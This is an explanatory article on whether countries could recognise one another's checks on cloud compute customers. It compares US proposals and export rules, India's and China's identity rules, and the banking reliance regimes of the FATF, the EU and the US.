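# Mutual recognition of cloud customer verification between countries

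## What would it mean to accept another country's cloud customer checks?

Under mutual recognition of cloud customer verification, each country would accept some or all of the checks that companies renting out computing power make on their customers under the other country's rules, in place of its own checks. The checking country is the one whose rules and supervision govern a check, and the accepting country is the one that treats the check as satisfying its own rules. Customer verification, often called know-your-customer or KYC, means establishing who a customer is, who owns or controls it and, where the rules require it, what it wants the service for.

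As of December 2026, there was no publicly known agreement between countries to recognise each other's checks on cloud customers. Banks, product-testing laboratories, financial regulators, and data protection and electronic identity authorities have longer experience of accepting foreign checks and approvals. Most of the evidence on how recognition might work for cloud customers is drawn by analogy from those fields.

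### What a compute provider sells and what it knows

A compute provider, also called a cloud or infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider, rents out the machines in its data centres over the internet. The important machines for advanced AI are AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations that AI models need. Developers link thousands of them to train a large model. A customer who rents chips never takes possession of them, so the provider keeps control that a seller of chips would give up. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that ordinary billing already lets a provider monitor and control how much each customer uses. The provider can also end the rental at any time, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip that has left the country.

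Some of the information providers hold about customers is more reliable than the rest. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed some of them. At sign-up, a provider typically records a customer's name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses and device type, much of which the customer can falsify. Billing also produces a record of which hardware the customer ordered and for how many hours, and the customer would find this record very hard or impossible to alter. Providers generally cannot see the customer's code or data, because they design their services to keep these private.

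A regulator can use the billing record to estimate roughly how much computing a customer could have done. Two thousand chips rented for 30 days come to 1.44 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second (a round figure for illustration), the customer could have carried out at most about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The regulator cannot tell from this figure whether the customer trained one large model or several small ones, or left the chips idle. The estimate is also tied to an account, so its usefulness depends on someone knowing who is behind the account.

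### The steps of a customer check

The model for such checks comes from banking, where they are usually called customer due diligence (CDD). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body against money laundering, wrote the international standard for financial institutions. CFATF, its Caribbean counterpart, gives the text in *Recommendation 10*. A bank must identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources. It must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and understand the purpose of the relationship. It must then keep monitoring the account to see that transactions fit what it knows about the customer.

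Egan and Heim (2023) adapted these steps to the cloud in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. To verify identity, they suggest that a provider collect proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers, and check them against government registries. For ownership, they borrow a US definition of a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 percent of it. The customer would describe in general terms how it plans to use the computing power, and the provider would investigate any companies to which the customer sublets it. The provider would also keep records of the large requests it granted and refused. It would later monitor for a contract that outgrows the stated project, or a pattern of use that suggests the customer is training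 a model when it had mentioned only running one.

Some of these steps produce more reliable results than others. A registry can confirm that a company exists, but Egan and Heim concede that a provider will often struggle to verify a customer's declared use. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess the user and the use separately. They rate enhanced KYC, which searches corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies, as moderately effective. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business. Their subject is chip sales, but they note that cloud providers could make the same comparison. They also describe KYC as a screen to apply before a sale, unsuited to continuing monitoring, so a check may be out of date within months.

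### Why governments want these checks

Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace the American effort to three separate policies. The oldest concerns cybercrime. In the SolarWinds breach, hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks partly through cloud services, and in January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules making cloud companies verify foreign customers. The second concerns export control. From October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips abroad. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, says its newest rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round chip restrictions through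 data centres in third countries. The third concerns oversight of advanced AI, since a government that knows who is renting very large amounts of computing power knows roughly who is training the most capable models.

Egan and Heim's proposal of October 2023 addressed the second and third motives together. Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI development, and Egan and Heim designed a scheme that the US government would impose on providers. In-depth checks would begin at a threshold of total computation, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models. They said this would have covered only a handful of models at the time, and that government and industry would revise the threshold as training methods changed. Providers would count chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Customers who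 reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. Providers would also report customers who matched a government profile of high risk, and a new unit in the Commerce Department would enforce the scheme with penalties.

Egan and Heim feared that a purely American scheme for checking cloud customers would drive privacy-minded customers to countries with looser rules, and they recommended an intergovernmental body, modelled on the FATF, to align standards and share information about risks. Allison and Triolo also saw a political problem. Three American companies held about two thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure in 2024, so a US requirement to report on foreign customers would send sensitive details about other countries' AI companies to Washington. French AI experts had already raised this objection in a report to President Macron.

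### A rental that crosses three countries

Suppose a company in country A rents 2,000 AI chips for a month to train an AI model. It signs the contract with a reseller in country B. The reseller has no data centre and rents out computing power that it buys from a compute provider whose chips are in country C.

Several parties may now have to examine the same customer. The reseller needs the customer's details for billing and to meet any requirements in country B's law. The provider in C has a contract only with the reseller, but C's rules may require it to check the company that will use the chips. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* describes an earlier US proposal with this design as a strict KYC regime for American providers and, through them, for their resellers around the world.

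If the chips are subject to US export law, a fourth country is involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires both data centres and chip exporters to carry out due diligence on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. The rule targets companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the threshold for a data centre's service to these companies is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip computing power. An order for 2,000 chips exceeds that threshold if each chip is rated above 6,000 TPP.

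The customer's bank in country A has probably already seen most of the same documents. The same certificate of incorporation and shareholder chart might therefore be checked four times, under the laws of four countries.

### Harmonisation, recognition, equivalence and reliance

Countries can reduce this repetition in several ways, which are easy to confuse.

Harmonisation means countries adopt the same rules. The FATF's members, for instance, write its 40 recommendations into their own laws. Harmonisation alone does not remove any checks, because countries B and C could have identical rules and still each require their own check of the company from A.

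Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's checks, tests or approvals. For example, two governments might agree that a radio tested by an approved laboratory in either country can be sold in both.

In an equivalence decision, one country rules that another's laws and supervision achieve the same result as its own, and it can do so without getting anything in return. The European Commission makes this kind of decision when it finds that a foreign country protects personal data adequately, which allows companies to send Europeans' data there without special authorisation.

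Reliance takes place between companies. A bank that takes on a client from another bank may use the identity file the other bank compiled, but it normally remains responsible for any mistakes in the file.

These can work together. Country C might rule that B's regime is equivalent and then let providers in C rely on files from resellers in B. Most writing about cloud checks focuses on harmonisation. Egan and Heim propose an intergovernmental body to align standards, and Heim and colleagues think it would be useful to standardise identity requirements across jurisdictions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international regulator require all large providers to check their customers. Allison and Triolo's proposal is closer to recognition. AI developers would report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information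 under agreed criteria. American cloud companies would confirm that a report had been made, without routinely passing its contents to the US government.

### What the accepting country accepts

"Accepting a check" can mean at least four things, and they ask for very different amounts of trust.

Country C could accept facts about the customer, such as that the company in A exists under a certain registration number, that two named people own it, and that the reseller examined their identity documents on a certain date. C would have to trust that the file is accurate and recent, but could draw its own conclusions from it. The only fact on file about intended use may be what the customer said it was.

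C could also accept the reseller's procedure, checking that the reseller generally verifies customers properly without asking to see each file. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 has a similar provision. It makes certain chip exports to China conditional on the foreign recipient using rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

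A good written procedure is worth little if nobody enforces it, so C may want to know how well B's regulator supervises resellers. Accepting that oversight means relying on the regulator to inspect resellers and punish bad ones. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. A foreign government that had read only the statute before then would have greatly overestimated how many banks complied.

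Finally, C could accept the decision to admit the customer, so that anyone the reseller may lawfully serve in B may also use chips in C. This goes much further than the other three, because an admission decision combines facts with national policy. Suppose the reseller finds that the company in A has a Chinese parent. If B has no restriction on such customers, the reseller records the parent and signs the contract. C may forbid the same rental or require a licence for it, even if it agrees with B on all the facts. Egan and Heim's examples of high-risk customers include companies on US restricted lists and companies with strong ties to a "country of concern", and B might name other companies and other countries, or none. If C accepted only the facts, it would commit itself only to not having them established again.

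### Which repeated checks could go

In the example, B is the checking country and C is the accepting country. If C accepted only the facts in the reseller's file, the work would divide roughly as follows.

| Step | Who may have to do it today | If C accepts B's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and registration | Reseller, provider, chip exporter | The reseller checks once and passes on the file |
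| Beneficial owners | Reseller, provider, chip exporter | The same, if B and C define ownership alike |
| Intended use | Reseller and provider | The customer's statement travels; C may ask for more |
| Comparison with restricted lists | Each party, under its own country's lists | No change |
| Record-keeping | Each party | Each keeps records, but the provider may hold a copy or have a right to the original |
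| Monitoring of use | Reseller and provider | No change |
| Decision to admit | Reseller and provider | No change |

The chip exporter would benefit only if the United States, or whichever country controlled the export, also accepted B's facts, because an agreement between B and C cannot waive a third government's rules.

Recognition would therefore mainly save the work of collecting and verifying documents about identity and ownership. Even then, if B required checks on owners with 25 percent of a company and C on owners with 10 percent, a file that was complete in B would have gaps in C. Recognition also might not excuse a provider from acting on what it notices itself. Under US export law, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, a chip seller is not responsible for what a reseller does later unless the seller has "knowledge" of a planned diversion. But warning signs create a duty to inquire,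 and the seller may not deliberately avoid information. A similar principle for cloud services would require the provider in C to ask about a suspicious order even if the reseller's file had no problems.

Companies on both sides of the border keep monitoring because each sees a different part of the rental. The provider in C can meter all the chips that the reseller uses, but may not know which of the reseller's customers is using them. The reseller knows its customers but cannot see what they rent elsewhere. The company from A could order 500 chips through each of four resellers and appear to each as a medium-sized customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of KYC for computing power: a single provider can run the checks with little technical difficulty, but a customer it refuses can spread its work over several providers or jurisdictions.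 Accepting one another's files would not by itself expose such a customer. The providers would also have to compare their customer lists, which may raise competition law problems in the United States. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

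## Which cloud customer checks do governments require today?

The United States requires one check on cloud customers and has proposed another. Under an export control rule in force since 19 November 2026, data centres that use advanced American chips, wherever they are, must find out whether their large customers belong to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American compute providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, but as far as is publicly known it has never issued a final rule. India and China have their own identity rules, which are older than either American scheme.

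### The 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require each American provider to write and follow a customer identification programme. The programme would describe how the provider collects identifying information, verifies foreign customers and stores the records. Providers could design their own procedures to suit their size, products and risks, as long as those procedures gave them a "reasonable belief" that they knew who each customer was.

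Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to obtain at least a name, an address, the means and source of payment, an email address and a telephone number. It would also record the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, and when. A company would have to give its principal place of business, the jurisdiction under whose laws it was organised, the places from which it would use the service, and its beneficial owners, whom the provider would verify in the same way as the customer. The Bureau decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome. In an earlier consultation, companies had told it that providers collected no uniform set of data, although most asked for an email address and a payment method.

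A provider could verify identity with documents, other methods, or both. It would have to set out in its programme when it would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when it would close an account it could not verify. Customers would have to report new beneficial owners, and the provider would periodically recheck its information. It would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

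The required data did not include how the customer planned to use the computing power, but the Bureau addressed AI training separately. A provider that knew a foreign customer was using its service to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks would have to report the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run to the Commerce Department. The Department would later set the technical conditions for such a model, possibly including an amount of computation.

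The proposal covered far more than AI chips, including free trials, ordinary rented servers and proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic. The Bureau estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper figure includes every American telecommunications reseller, most of which probably do not sell cloud services.

American customers would have been largely exempt, because a provider could stop checking once it had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were American. The main duty also would not have applied to foreign subsidiaries of American providers, because the Bureau accepted the argument that the president's order did not cover them. A German company renting directly from an American provider would have faced the check. If it signed with the provider's German subsidiary instead, the requirement might have depended on whether the subsidiary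 counted as a reseller of its parent's service.

### Duties passed on to foreign resellers

Foreign resellers were one of the Bureau's main concerns. Hackers could rent American servers through a reseller that did not track its customers' identities, and American investigators then had trouble getting that information through legal process.

The Bureau planned to control these resellers through their American suppliers. An American provider could do business only with foreign resellers whose customer identification programmes met the same standards for verification and records. The provider would have to collect information from each reseller, certify the reseller's programme to the Commerce Department every year, and hand over a copy of the programme within ten days if the Department asked. If it received evidence that a reseller was not following the programme, it would have to take steps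 to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

In the earlier example of a rental across three countries, suppose the provider in country C is American. The reseller in country B would have to meet American standards even if B's law already required it to check the same customers. It could use the same documents for both purposes, but the provider would be certifying compliance with American rules, and a favourable inspection by B's regulator would not replace that certificate.

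The Bureau allowed more sharing within the United States. An American reseller could agree with its supplier to adopt the supplier's written programme as its own. This is a limited kind of reliance, since the reseller would still have to identify its own customers.

The Department would have supervised providers mostly through their annual certificates. In these, providers would describe their verification tools, list their foreign resellers and give the number of foreign accounts they had not managed to verify, with a plan for each. The Department could also inspect any programme, demand corrections and carry out compliance assessments. The Bureau asked for comments on whether to require internal or third-party audits. Violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

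### Exemptions and measures against whole countries

A provider could apply for an exemption for itself, for a particular foreign reseller, or for a type of account or customer. It would describe in writing the security practices it used to deter abuse. The Commerce Secretary would decide after consulting the heads of other departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, and the Director of National Intelligence.

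This was the closest the proposal came to accepting foreign checks. A provider might have argued that its reseller in B deserved an exemption for already verifying customers strictly under B's law. But the Secretary would still have been judging that one reseller's security practices, whereas an equivalence decision would have covered every reseller in B.

The proposal provided for judgements about countries only as grounds for restricting them. If significant numbers of people in a country were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or offering them to others who did, the Secretary could prohibit accounts for people there or attach conditions. A second measure applied to individual foreign companies and people. Before acting against a country, the Secretary would have to consider whether it had a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, under which each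 country helps gather evidence for the other's criminal cases. The Secretary would also consider how successful American investigators had been in getting information from that country. A good record might have saved a country from restrictions, but providers would still have had to identify its customers.

Commenters disagreed about whether the identity checks and special measures would work. Some told the Bureau that capable hackers would get round the checks. Others expected the special measures to send foreign customers to providers outside the United States.

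AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not enacted, using a copy of the text from March 2025. By then, the proposal had lost part of its legal basis. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which was the source of the duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training. The basic duty to identify foreign customers came from Trump's own order of January 2021.

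### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

Customer checks have since entered American law through export licensing. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how officials review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to buyers in China. Officials previously refused these applications by default, but now consider them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

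One condition is that the buyer screen remote users. The buyer's procedures must keep out military users and other prohibited parties, and the exporter must submit a description of these procedures to the Bureau. The exporter must also list the intended remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass models trained on the chips to users not named in the application, unless the Bureau authorises it.

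The Bureau is therefore willing to consider checks that a Chinese company will carry out under its own procedures. It reads a description of them, receives names and can use any method it thinks appropriate to confirm what it has been told. The Bureau reviews each buyer separately and makes the licensing decision itself, so none of this amounts to trusting Chinese supervision.

The rules for testing the chips are stricter. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips there and confirm their performance. The Bureau can withdraw the laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. The difference may exist because an American laboratory can test a chip before it leaves the country, while usually only the company running the data centre can identify the people who later sign up to use it.

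### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The January conditions apply to chips going to China, but not to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its export regulations, and took the same position in 2014.

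The law was stricter on shipping chips than on renting them out. As Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company receives them in another country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could not receive the chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre.

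The new rule, 15 CFR 744.24, narrows this gap. It applies to the chips, not directly to the rental contract. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that will provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to a restricted company. A restricted company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Officials review applications case by case.

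The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts providing that much computing power to a restricted company, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a business that had no part in the original export. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

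Data centres and chip exporters cannot avoid the rule by neglecting ownership checks, because "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and the details may change. According to Morrison Foerster, several of the Bureau's assertions about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal are contestable.

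### How many chips reach the threshold

The rule's threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million TPP. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s:

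12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The January 2026 rule provides a rough check on this figure. It describes the H200 as having a TPP below 21,000, so a customer would need at least 572 chips of that class, or a smaller number of faster chips, to exceed the threshold. The 2,000-chip rental in the earlier example would total about 31.6 million TPP if the chips were H100s, more than two and a half times the threshold.

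The Bureau adds together the chips in "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. Two linked sites that each provided 400 H100s to a restricted company would together exceed the limit, at about 12.6 million TPP. If the company instead rented 400 H100s from each of two unconnected operators, each rental would stay under the limit, at about 6.3 million TPP. Morrison Foerster advises operators to work out whether their sites count as linked, and whether to separate the computing power they provide to restricted companies from the rest.

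Because TPP measures speed, it also does not reflect how long a customer uses the chips. A rental of 750 H100s falls just under the threshold, but over a year those chips could perform at most about 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> eight-bit operations. Renting 800 H100s for one day would exceed the threshold, though they could perform only about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Egan and Heim proposed a threshold for in-depth checks based on the total amount of computation, which would have ranked the year-long rental above the one-day rental.

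### Headquarters, parent companies and use

The November rule requires different information about customers than the 2024 proposal would have. Under the proposal, a beneficial owner was always an individual with substantial control or a 25 percent share, whereas a licence under the November rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a company in Singapore belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which is run from a head office in Shanghai. Its largest individual shareholder, a Canadian, owns 30 percent. A provider following the 2024 proposal would record the Canadian and anyone who exercised substantial control, but the minimum data would not include the holding company or its head office, which a data centre following the November rule would need to know. Conversely, suppose a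 Chinese citizen owns 30 percent of a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore. The provider would record that person as a beneficial owner, and the data centre's due diligence should also find the shareholding, but the shareholding alone would not make the company restricted.

This limits how much a foreign identity check could help. A data centre in country C could use a reseller's file from country B to confirm the customer's name and registration. But if the file only identified individuals with 25 percent ownership, the data centre would still have to trace the chain of parent companies. Selling through a reseller does not remove this requirement, because the rule covers indirect access to computing power.

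The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A data centre that wants to use this exemption needs some basis for believing that its customer is running a recommender system and not training a general-purpose model on the same chips. Since the data centre normally cannot inspect the work, it may have to rely largely on the customer's own description.

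### What third countries face

The same rule introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips to restricted users. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consultation. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need this licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

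The exemption depends on a company's nationality, not on the quality of its customer checks. A Malaysian operator that verifies every customer thoroughly needs a licence for new chips, while an American company building in Malaysia may not need one, although Malaysian authorities would presumably have the same powers over both sites.

The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering the country's status in the American export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

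A government that hosts large data centres therefore has a reason to start checking their customers itself, if only to show that it does not tolerate evasion. Domestic checks could also give it something to offer when negotiating recognition. But the American rule enforces a policy about particular countries, most importantly China. A host government that wanted its data centres to keep serving Chinese companies might be willing to verify those companies' identities but not to turn them away.

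### Identity rules in India and China

India's rule is closer to a general customer check. In April 2022 the national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, directed data centres and providers of cloud services, virtual servers and virtual private networks (VPNs) to register information about their customers. They must record each customer's validated name, address and contact number, "ownership pattern" and assigned internet addresses, along with the dates and purpose of hire. They must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves.

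CERT-In wanted these records for investigating cyber incidents, so the directions set no threshold for computing power and treat a customer renting one small server the same as an AI company. They go further than the 2024 American proposal by requiring a stated purpose and longer storage. They are less precise about ownership, since they require an "ownership pattern" without specifying a percentage or how far up a chain of companies a provider should look. Several VPN companies, whose business depends on customers' privacy, removed their servers from India in 2022 instead of collecting the information.

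China relies on real-name registration. Its Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, required network operators to obtain users' real identities before giving them internet access, registering domain names or providing certain communication services, and to refuse service to anyone who would not provide this information. The provision did not explicitly mention renting computing power, but large Chinese cloud companies require real-name registration from customers who rent servers in mainland China. The main aim is to let the authorities link online activity to a real person or organisation, rather than to identify a foreign customer's ultimate parent, which the American export rule requires.

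An Indian or Chinese provider could therefore verify a customer properly and still lack the facts an American official needed. Below is a comparison of the American proposal, the American rules now in force, and the Indian and Chinese requirements.

| Measure | Who must check | Whom | Main purpose | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US customer identification proposal, January 2024 (no known final rule) | American compute providers; foreign resellers through their American suppliers | Foreign customers and their beneficial owners | Tracing and deterring malicious cyber activity | US Commerce Department |
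| US licence conditions for chip sales to China, January 2026 (in force) | The chip buyer, with information passed on by the exporter | Remote users of the chips | Keeping chips from military and other prohibited users | US Bureau of Industry and Security |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 (in force, open for comment) | Data centres and chip exporters, inside or outside the United States | Customers with possible links to China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries; licence needed above 12 million TPP | Preventing companies from getting round chip export controls | US Bureau of Industry and Security |
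| India's CERT-In directions, April 2022 | Data centres and cloud, virtual server and VPN providers | Their customers, whatever the size of the rental | Investigating cyber incidents | CERT-In |
| China's real-name rules, from 2017 | Network operators, including cloud companies in practice | Users of the services covered | Connecting online activity to a real identity | Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities |

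## How do banks rely on customer checks made abroad?

A bank can use the checks that a foreign bank has made on a customer if the foreign bank follows comparable rules, answers to a supervisor and can produce its documents on request. The bank using the checks normally remains responsible for them, and it has to monitor the account itself. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) set these terms in its Recommendation 17, and the EU has written them into law. The United States is stricter because its banks can formally rely only on institutions that US federal regulators supervise.

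These rules apply to banks and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties. They are only an analogy for compute providers, which they do not cover.

### What the FATF allows

CFATF's *Recommendation 17* reproduces the FATF's text, which says countries "may permit" banks to rely on third parties. A government can meet the standard without accepting any foreign checks, and a bank whose government permits reliance can still choose to do its own checks.

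Suppose a company from country A has banked in country B for years and now wants an account with a bank in country C. If C permits it, the bank in C can rely on checks by the bank in B to establish who the company is, who its beneficial owners are and what it wants the account for.

The bank in C must obtain the necessary information on these points immediately. Supporting documents, such as copies of passports and share registers, may stay in B, but the bank in C must take adequate steps to ensure it can get copies without delay when it asks. An inspector in C can then examine the evidence even though a bank in B collected it.

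The bank in C must also be satisfied that some authority regulates, supervises or monitors the bank in B, and that the bank in B has measures to meet the FATF's standards for due diligence and record-keeping. Banks cannot rely on an unsupervised firm, even one that keeps careful records. Besides financial institutions, the FATF lets banks rely only on certain supervised businesses and professions, such as lawyers and accountants.

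C's government decides which countries these third parties may be based in. In doing so, it should consider what is known about the level of risk in each country. The FATF's evaluations of national systems are one source of this information.

### Why monitoring stays with the bank

Recommendation 17 does not cover monitoring. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority says that monitoring includes keeping customer information up to date (AMLA, 2026). The bank in B cannot watch transactions for the bank in C because it does not see the payments through the account in C.

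The file from B also describes the company as it was on a particular date. The bank in C can ask for copies, but Recommendation 17 does not require the bank in B to report a later change of ownership. The bank in C has to find this out for itself, unless the banks' contract requires such updates. A compute provider would have the same problem if another company bought a reseller's customer halfway through a rental.

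### Reliance and outsourcing

Banks also hire other firms to make checks for them, which the FATF treats separately from reliance, as outsourcing or agency. The hired firm follows the bank's procedures, and the bank controls how well the firm carries them out. In reliance, the bank in B follows its own procedures, has its own legal duty to make the check, and usually already has its own relationship with the customer.

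For this reason, under Recommendation 17, only reliance depends on foreign supervision. A compute provider in C could hire a verification company in B without any agreement between the two governments, and the provider would supervise the work. But this would not save the customer from A much trouble, because it would still have to go through both C's procedure and the reseller's, although it might deal with someone nearby who spoke its language.

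The 2024 American proposal for cloud customers had features of both reliance and outsourcing. Foreign resellers would have checked their own customers, as in reliance, but their American suppliers would have held the resellers to American standards, which is closer to the control a bank has over an outsourced service.

### Reliance within one corporate group

The conditions are easier to meet if the banks in B and C belong to the same group. C's authorities may accept that the group's common programme satisfies the conditions on document access and supervision. They may also waive the country-risk condition if the group's policies adequately reduce a higher risk in B.

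In return, the group must apply the FATF's standards on due diligence, record-keeping and internal anti-money-laundering programmes, and a competent authority must supervise at group level how effectively it does so. The FATF expects the parent bank's home authority to be involved in understanding the group's policies and controls, and the host authorities in doing so for local branches and subsidiaries. The easier treatment is reasonable because a parent company can order all its branches to keep files in the same way, and its home authority can check that they do.

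Large cloud companies have a similar structure. If one company owned both the reseller in B and the data centre in C, it could easily keep a single file on the customer. But no home authority supervises customer checks across the whole group. Even the 2024 proposal would not have given the Commerce Department that role, because the proposal's main duty left out foreign subsidiaries. A group route for compute would also favour the largest companies, because an independent reseller in B would still have to meet every condition separately.

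### The EU's version

The EU's rules are in Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from 10 July 2027. According to its preamble, the EU lets firms rely on other firms' checks so that customers do not have to be identified repeatedly. Under the EU's *Article 48 General provisions relating to reliance on other obliged entities* (2024), a firm may rely on another firm, inside or outside the EU, for the same three parts of the check as in the FATF standard: identity, beneficial ownership and purpose.

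The other firm must apply the regulation's requirements for due diligence and records if it is in the EU, or equivalent ones if it is in a third country. In both cases, the authorities must supervise it in a way consistent with EU law.

The firm that wants to rely on the foreign check has to judge whether these conditions hold. It must consider the geographical risk factors in the regulation's annexes and any relevant guidance from the European Commission, AMLA or other authorities. Articles 48 to 50 do not provide for a list of approved countries, so two banks in Frankfurt could reach opposite conclusions about the same country.

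EU firms may not rely on firms established in third countries that the Commission has listed because of weaknesses in their controls or threats to the EU's financial system. An EU firm may still rely on its own branches and subsidiaries in those countries if the group conditions are met. This exception does not mention an EU subsidiary relying on a parent company in a listed country.

To use the group route, a firm must rely only on information from within its group. The group must apply the EU's rules or equivalent ones throughout, and its home supervisor must oversee this at group level. The details are still being developed. Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA consults on group wide requirements and business wide risk assessment* (2026) reports that AMLA opened a consultation on draft technical standards in April 2026.

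The EU's *Article 49 Process of reliance on another obliged entity* (2024) requires the firm that checked a customer to give the relying firm the information, and any documents requested, within five working days. The documents include whatever the firm used, such as data from an electronic identity system, to verify the customer and, where relevant, the beneficial owners. The two firms must set out the terms in a written agreement, though a group may use an internal procedure instead.

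The EU's *Article 50 Guidelines on reliance on other obliged entities* (2024) requires AMLA to issue guidelines by 10 July 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply, so firms may have little time to study them beforehand. The guidelines must cover when a firm may rely on another firm's information, including for remote checks, what each firm is responsible for, and how supervisors should approach such reliance. According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), AMLA's overall timetable may differ from the one in the legislation, but existing guidelines from the European Banking Authority remain valid until AMLA replaces them.

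The EU's experience with beneficial ownership also shows how much detail a common standard needs. The EU acknowledges in the preamble that its members have used inconsistent methods to calculate indirect ownership, even though they were all under an obligation to collect ownership information. Suppose a woman owns 60 percent of a holding company, which in turn owns 40 percent of the customer. One method is to multiply the two shares:

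0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

On this calculation she owns 24 percent, just under the usual 25 percent threshold, and the file might not name her. Another method treats a person who controls the holding company as controlling its entire 40 percent stake, which would make her a beneficial owner. Two banks could each follow their national rules and still produce different files on the same company.

### The American rule

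US law does not have an equivalence test for relying on foreign banks. The current text of 31 CFR 1020.220, in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, allows a bank to rely on another financial institution for any procedure in its customer identification programme, but only if:

- the reliance is reasonable under the circumstances;
- the other institution is subject to a US rule requiring an anti-money-laundering programme, and has a "Federal functional regulator"; and
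- the other institution signs a contract to certify every year that it has implemented its programme and will carry out the specified parts of the bank's checks.

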